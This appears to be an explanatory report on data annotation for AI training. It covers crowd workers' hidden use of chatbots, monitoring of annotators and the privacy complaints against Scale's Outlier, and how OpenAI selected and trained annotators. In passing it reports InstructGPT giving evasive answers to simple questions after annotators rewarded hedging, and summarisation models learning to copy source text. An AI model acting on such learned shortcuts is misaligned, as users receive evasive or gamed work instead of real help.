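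### How common it is

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They estimated that workers used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

To detect them, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and ones ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It was 99% accurate on summaries it hadn't seen. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a more than 50% chance of being machine-written, and 15 a more than 98% chance. These counts give the two ends of the range. Keystroke records, which the classifier didn't use, supported the result. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything as human. It labelled ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract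 as machine-written.

With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't carry over to tasks such as labelling photographs.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study on Prolific, found that about a third of workers used a model when nobody mentioned AI use. The researchers then assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers not to use AI, and some made it harder to use by showing the abstract as an image or blocking copy and paste. The table gives the estimated share of workers who used a model.

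| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. Asking people to use their own words had almost no effect by itself.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes and pasting. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone they recruited had an approval rate above 98%, so selecting workers with good records did not prevent suspected AI use. Prolific's lower figure doesn't show that AI use there has fallen since 2023, because giving an opinion about drones is much less work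 than summarising a medical paper. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of which answers were machine-written.

Another study looked for AI agents, which can complete a survey without a person pasting anything. It found very little sign of them on most platforms, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* On Mechanical Turk, 16% of responses looked automated, but they probably came from older, scripted bots.

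In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have been better at spotting such answers or may have run more studies. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

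The evidence on expert annotators is mostly anecdotal. Scale's staff complained of machine-written submissions in the Bulba project, and a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. Neither account includes a rate of AI use. An expert saves more time per item by using AI than a crowd worker does, but also has more to lose if caught, so the figures for crowd workers could be too high or too low for expert work.

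### More agreement, less accuracy

Suppose three annotators compare each pair of chatbot replies and the buyer takes the majority's choice. Annotators who read carefully are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. Others paste the pair into the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same pair. The better reply comes first in half the pairs.

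| Annotators using the chatbot | Average kappa between two annotators | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 93.9% |
| One third | 0.52 | 89.7% |
| Two thirds | 0.69 | 83.3% |
| All | 1.00 | 80.0% |

As all the annotators switch to the chatbot, single labels become only five points less accurate, but the majority vote loses 14 points, because the three annotators the buyer pays now submit the same answer. Meanwhile, kappa rises. Real chatbots don't always give the same answer to the same question, but they do so often enough for this to matter. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT's labels agreed with one another more than those of crowd workers or trained annotators did on every task they tested.

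Gold questions can fail too, since they tend to be easy. Suppose the chatbot gets 98% of gold questions right and a careful reader gets 95%, but the careful reader does better on ordinary pairs. If the bonus requires 18 out of 20 gold questions, an annotator who uses the chatbot earns it 99% of the time and the careful reader 92%. Showing an annotator the same pair twice doesn't help either, since the chatbot will usually repeat its choice. Instructed attention checks are weaker still because, as Xu and Malkin note, language models arguably answer them better than people do.

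A vendor could catch annotators who copy chatbot answers by using gold questions that current chatbots get wrong. But an expert has to establish each correct answer, and the questions may stop working when a new model comes out. The vendor could also use open-ended checks. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users answered even simple attention checks in distinctive ways.

### When it harms the buyer

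A buyer orders preference labels to learn what people prefer. A chatbot's choice is at best a prediction of that, and the buyer could have asked the chatbot directly for a fraction of the price. The buyer loses the most information where people differ. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for the human ones.

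Similarly, a developer that pays a tax lawyer for knowledge its model lacks gets none of that knowledge if the lawyer submits a model's answer as their own.

Annotators' use of AI does the most harm in tests designed to be difficult for models. If an annotator copies the answer key from a model that is right 80% of the time, that model will score 100% on the test and a perfect model will score 80%. Buyers also choose questions for these tests because models get them wrong, so a model's answers to them are the least likely to be right.

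For many class labels, however, the buyer needs only the right answer. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, in tasks such as identifying the topic or the writer's stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. Models have improved greatly since. A buyer of such labels should welcome an annotator who consults a chatbot and corrects its mistakes, but has less reason to pay 50 cents to someone who only copies its answers.

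Banning AI can make the work worse. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled machine-written kept 40.1% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for those labelled human-written. Workers who were asked directly not to use AI kept fewer keywords, even in summaries labelled human-written. Xu and Malkin also found that blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of responses on Mechanical Turk.

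### Allowing it and asking for disclosure

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating, and ask whether text that someone has run through a spellchecker is synthetic. Santy and colleagues also argue that AI use isn't bad in itself. They recommend engaging tasks, which they consider more promising than aggressive policing.

The practical argument for letting annotators use AI is that a ban puts honest annotators at a disadvantage, because they work more slowly than those who break it. If annotators are allowed to use AI and record when they do, the buyer can keep the AI-assisted labels out of its preference data and use them elsewhere.

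People often don't disclose their use of AI. In the Prolific experiment, 31 workers left strong evidence of it, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly fast time, but only 11 admitted it. Scientific papers rarely disclose it either. Researchers at Peking University found that 76 of more than 75,000 papers declared the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had rules about it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

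Annotators who expect to lose pay or the project for admitting AI use will not disclose it. Where a buyer allows AI use and wants honest records, it therefore has to pay the same for work whether or not the annotator reports using AI. For preference labels, the buyer could ask for the annotator's own choice before showing the chatbot's, which would preserve both the independent judgement and any correction.

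### AI as the reviewer

Vendors and buyers can also use models to check people's work. In the earlier order of 50,000 comparisons, having a person review one in five costs $18,000. A model could check all 50,000 for $1,500, even at ten times the price per label that Gilardi and colleagues paid.

How well an AI reviewer works depends on what the vendor does when it disagrees with the annotator. If a careful annotator is right about 85% of pairs and the reviewer about 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 29 of every 100 pairs, and the annotator will be right on 17 of those. If the vendor treats every disagreement as the annotator's error, most of the errors it counts against the annotator will be the reviewer's. An annotator who pasted the pairs into the same model would get a perfect score, because the labels would match the reviewer's.

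The same reviewer is much more useful if it only chooses which labels a person should check. An accurate person who checked the 29% of labels it disputed would find 80% of the careful annotator's errors, whereas checking a random 29% would find 29% of them. This method still finds none of the errors made by the annotator who used the same model as the reviewer, so the vendor also needs a person to check some labels at random.

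Models can also find things that people miss. When Velutharambath and colleagues sorted 127 written responses by theme, a language model suggested two themes that the human readers hadn't listed. Its list also contained many near-duplicates, so the researchers still had to go through it themselves.

### Text detectors and false accusations

Ready-made detectors performed poorly in 2023. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier did far better, but they had trained it for that one task, using summaries old enough that people must have written them. A buyer starting a new kind of task today has no such human work to train a classifier on.

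People who often use language models can be good at recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked annotators to judge whether 300 articles were written by people or by AI. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. But paying five people to read every submission is expensive, and annotators' answers are often much shorter than articles, which may make them harder to judge.

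A detector's fairness also depends on how many annotators use AI. Suppose it catches 80% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 80% of all answers are machine-written, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are human-written. If only 8% of all answers are machine-written, 42% of the flagged answers are human-written. An annotator who submits 50 answers written without AI has a 92% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, assuming the detector's mistakes are independent.

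Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen AI-generated answers, 39% rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers. The signs they relied on most were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, but a fluent writer who knows the subject may show both without using AI.

Preference labels contain no text for a detector to examine, and a click looks the same whether the annotator or an AI chose it. Vendors that want to detect AI use in this work have to monitor the annotators.

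### Monitoring and the complaints against Outlier

Recording keystrokes gives better evidence of AI use than reading the finished text, but it can also mislead. In the Mechanical Turk study, workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but the classifier, at its stricter setting, labelled 26 of those 41 as human. Many workers had copied phrases from the abstract. Blocking paste removes this evidence, and neither recording keystrokes nor blocking paste reveals whether an annotator is using a chatbot on their phone.

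On some Outlier projects, Scale can capture an annotator's screen about once a minute, including any private messages that are visible, according to an August 2026 notice summarised in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Annotators can refuse the screen captures, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

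Outlier also checks identities. AlgorithmWatch described a black market in accounts, which gives vendors a reason to do this. But a face scan shows only who is at the computer, so a lawyer who passes it can still paste the question into a chatbot.

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It filed two with the Austrian regulator and one each with the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Scale collects huge amounts of personal data and forces workers through invasive biometric checks to earn money. noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, but each complaint concerns one worker.

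*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports allegations that Outlier ran advertising and analytics trackers while people worked, made them repeat identity checks through a company called Persona, and did not answer their requests for their own data. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one tracker, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input.

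Scale replied the next day that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate" and that it discloses its practices and requires consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. It also said that annotators switch on the screen recorder themselves. In its own notice, however, Scale cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR, which requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights.

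Preventing fraud is a plausible reason for identity checks and some record of activity, but it doesn't explain sending data to advertising networks, which Outlier's privacy policy describes as marketing. noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

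## Choosing, instructing and training annotators

Vendors monitor annotators' screens partly because they know little about the people they hire. They could instead choose annotators carefully, explain the work and tell them about their mistakes. In two projects, one in 2019 and one in 2020, OpenAI used human preferences to train models that summarise text, and several researchers worked on both. OpenAI left most of the selection, instruction and feedback to a vendor in the first project and handled them directly in the second.

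### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, bought up to 60,000 comparisons each for Reddit posts and news articles from Scale AI. Annotators read the text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers supplied a few lines of instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a small trusted group, used the items that group agreed on as gold questions, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

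The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the poster's own summary 97% of the time.

Annotators had a good reason to prefer copied summaries, because their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, against eight of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they also suspected that annotators were checking for copying as a shortcut, since this can be done very quickly. If Scale's trusted group took the same shortcut, annotators who used it would have scored better on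 the gold questions.

Scale delivered labels continuously while the model trained, so the researchers often noticed that quality had fallen only after a training run had ended. They don't report how Scale paid the freelancers, so it is unclear whether a piece rate encouraged the shortcut.

### A closer working relationship

For the second project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, recruited annotators through Scale, another vendor called Lionbridge and the freelance marketplace Upwork, but managed them directly:

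1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early annotators, and only then wrote the instructions.
2. New annotators did paid training. On some items they learned at once which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement.
3. Annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss.
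4. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and showed annotators where they had disagreed.

The researchers paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers dismissed the lowest performers.

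Agreement with the researchers rose sharply. The raw percentages aren't comparable, because guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The table therefore also shows agreement after a simple correction for chance, calculated in the same way as kappa.

| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two | 2019, corrected | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
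| Researcher and annotator | 38% | 77% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 72% | 0.28 | 0.44 |

These are the figures for Reddit posts. The 2019 paper gives 38% for researchers and annotators in a table but 46% in its text, and the 2020 figure falls to 73% when averaged over all the training data. Even with the less favourable numbers, the corrected figure rises from 0.28 to 0.46. Agreement between researchers hardly changed, so the task probably hadn't become much easier.

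The models also improved. Annotators preferred summaries from a small model trained on the new labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

### Other things that changed

The newer models may have done better for reasons other than better labels. The 2020 project also used larger models, collected labels in batches, and started from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. In the 2019 project, that starting point alone cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% for news, with labels from the same vendor.

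The annotators' opinion of copying is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on model training. In 2020 annotators rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, a clear change from the 97% preference a year earlier. But the human-written summaries had also improved, because the researchers had filtered out very short ones, which were often bad.

On news articles, the 2020 annotators still preferred the first three sentences to the published summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases of strong preference. In 13, the published summary left out a key point, and in ten it contained information that wasn't in the article. They judged the annotators' choices reasonable, which suggests that some of what looked like a shortcut in 2019 was sound judgement too.

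Agreement was also higher partly because the researchers trained annotators to agree with them and kept those who did. Close management did not remove the bias towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a guideline average score of six out of seven. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group, so it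 asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement, but its main purpose was to find people who notice harmful content. The second group's higher agreement also doesn't prove that its labels were better.

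Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. All of them found the instructions clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. The other two were neutral.

### What developers disclose now

Few developers now publish this much about their annotators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including one on the instructions they give to people who produce data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall overstates how much disclosure declined. But individual companies' scores also fell, OpenAI's by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

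Academic papers on language processing also often leave out annotators' training, pay and agreement figures, though they frequently report how researchers recruited annotators and how much those annotators labelled. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Reporting had improved since 2018.

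*MENLO* (2025) gives a fuller account of the annotators who rated chatbot replies in 47 languages. A vendor supplied three annotators per language, who had to pass a fluency test. For each of 43 languages, the researchers also hired an expert after a 30-minute interview, trained them closely and used their labels to find errors in the vendor's.

### Measuring honest working time

An annotator may hurry because the vendor has underestimated how long the work takes. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines*, advice from a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and labour groups, recommends running a pilot with people like the eventual annotators. The pilot should measure the whole job, including reading the instructions, training and checking an answer before submitting it. The buyer then sets a rate per item that gives annotators at least a local living wage.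 If *w* is the hourly wage, *t* the hours a careful annotator needs per item, *s* the hours of instructions and training, and *n* the number of items she completes, the rate is

$$\text{rate} = w\left(t + \frac{s}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a vendor promises annotators $30 an hour and pays $3 for each comparison of chatbot replies, because it estimates that a comparison takes six minutes and allows nothing for training. If careful comparisons take nine minutes, an annotator who trains for three hours and then does 100 comparisons earns $16.67 an hour. To earn the promised $30, she would have to finish each comparison in about four minutes. The rate should be $5.40 per comparison.

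Even a fair piece rate rewards hurrying, unlike the hourly wage OpenAI paid in 2020. Paying for training separately is also safer than including it in the piece rate, because an annotator whose project ends after 20 comparisons would recover only $18 of the $90 her training time was worth.

A pilot can give a misleading time estimate if the people timed aren't typical of the annotators. *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) set a rate of 50 cents per example after its researchers did the task themselves for six hours, but people who designed a task may be faster than newcomers. A pilot that pays per item also misleads, because it measures how long hurried work takes. Buyers can correct the rate later, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, which raised pay to $12 an hour if its time estimate had been too low.

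Formal pilots seem to be rare. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people in the United States who had ordered data work, mostly on Mechanical Turk. Among those who explained how they estimated how long a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine timed colleagues and three ran a formal pilot with workers. Eleven chose the pay more or less arbitrarily.

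No experiment covered here compares labels from projects with and without a pilot. The case for pilots is based on evidence that time pressure and piece rates make people work faster and sometimes less accurately.

### Examples, questions and training

Careful annotators still produce bad labels if they don't know what the buyer wants. Partnership on AI recommends instructions with examples of both correct and incorrect work. Clear instructions have the most direct evidence of any of these practices. In the experiment on wheelchair access, full rules raised accuracy by about 11 points.

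Examples help only with problems the buyer has anticipated. The 100 examples in OpenAI's 2019 project came with no rule about copying, and a pilot in which annotators explained their choices might have exposed the gap. Instructions can also introduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT gave evasive answers to simple questions partly because they had told annotators to reward replies that admitted uncertainty.

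A channel for questions helps annotators with cases that the instructions don't cover. In the 2020 project, researchers who worked separately agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion therefore seems to settle many disagreements, such as whether a small inaccuracy matters more than a missing detail. The buyer can then add the decision to the instructions for everyone.

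Training lets annotators make their first mistakes before their labels are used. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a machine translation study, annotators reviewed a few labelled examples and discussed difficult cases before they began. Annotators have a reason to skim training if it is unpaid. None of these projects measured how much training alone improved the labels.

### Feedback and appeals

Annotators can repeat an error for months if nobody tells them about it. A bonus or a longer target time won't help an annotator who believes that more detail is always better, but seeing why a reviewer preferred a shorter reply might change her mind. The rise in agreement in 2020 is consistent with this, although OpenAI introduced feedback at the same time as its other changes. Feedback also spreads the reviewer's mistakes, so it works best when the reviewer gives a reason that the annotator can dispute.

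Letting annotators contest rejections helps correct reviewers' mistakes. In the earlier audit example, half of the labels that a 95% accurate auditor disputed were right. If an annotator can point out that a state has changed its deadline for returning deposits, the buyer can correct the answer key as well as her record. An annotator who can't appeal has a reason to give the answer she expects the reviewer to want.

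Rejections can also do lasting damage to a worker's approval rating on Mechanical Turk. Rothschild and colleagues describe requesters who reject legitimate work in bulk to get it for free, and workers who then take very badly paid tasks to rebuild their ratings. They call for a way to appeal rejections, and Partnership on AI recommends paying for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. Neither tested whether appeals improve labels. A buyer could get some evidence by counting how many appeals succeed, since frequent successes would mean its checks are unreliable.

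### The cost of close management

Stiennon and colleagues say their data collection was expensive and took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. If 15% of the work on an order for 50,000 comparisons came from a shared pool, the pool alone would cost the vendor about $26,500, for roughly 8,800 extra comparisons at $3 each.

Close contact with annotators is easier in a small team, which is why OpenAI limited the InstructGPT team to about 40 people. Forty people working full time could finish 5,000 hours of comparisons in just over three weeks, so a large order doesn't necessarily need a large team. Small teams are much less practical for work in dozens of languages or professions. In those cases, it may be more realistic to train a few experts closely and check everyone else against them, as in *MENLO*.

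Stricter selection can also bring little benefit. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from the annotators who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model did not improve. These annotators had already passed the initial training, so the result is a reason not to keep tightening selection, but it does not justify admitting everyone.

### Whose judgement counts

Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers narrows the range of opinion in the data. The buyer may want this when annotators judge the accuracy of a summary, but when they judge humour, politics or politeness, it can make the chatbot reflect the tastes of a few people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, did not represent everyone the model would affect.

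"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether the preferences carried over to other people by dividing the annotators into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same screened team.

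A vendor's recruitment can unintentionally narrow the range of annotators' backgrounds. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, aimed to recruit annotators from diverse backgrounds to capture different habits, but 80% came from India and Nigeria, and the vendor generally looked for people with degrees.

### Poor tests of skill

Requesters often select annotators by indirect signs of skill, which Rothschild and colleagues call proxies. Their interviewees disagreed about what these should be. One required an approval rating of 95%, another 98% and a third 99%, while the minimum number of past tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Some accepted only native English speakers, although a fluent immigrant might do the job equally well. Some rejected work finished faster than they thought possible, which can exclude the people with the most practice. Many did not pay workers for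 taking qualification tests.

Proxies are sometimes useful. One interviewee found that paying much more for workers with Amazon's "Master" status was cheaper overall, because their results were so much better. Another stopped using that filter after reading that ordinary filters could find equally good workers. These are requesters' impressions, and Rothschild and colleagues didn't measure label quality.

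A test that closely resembles the job is easier to defend. For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), crowd workers had to pass an English test that mirrored the real work, though they also needed a 90% approval rating and 500 accepted tasks. OpenAI's paid training in 2020 both tested people in this way and taught them the job. But it set a minimum speed, so it could have turned away slow but accurate annotators.
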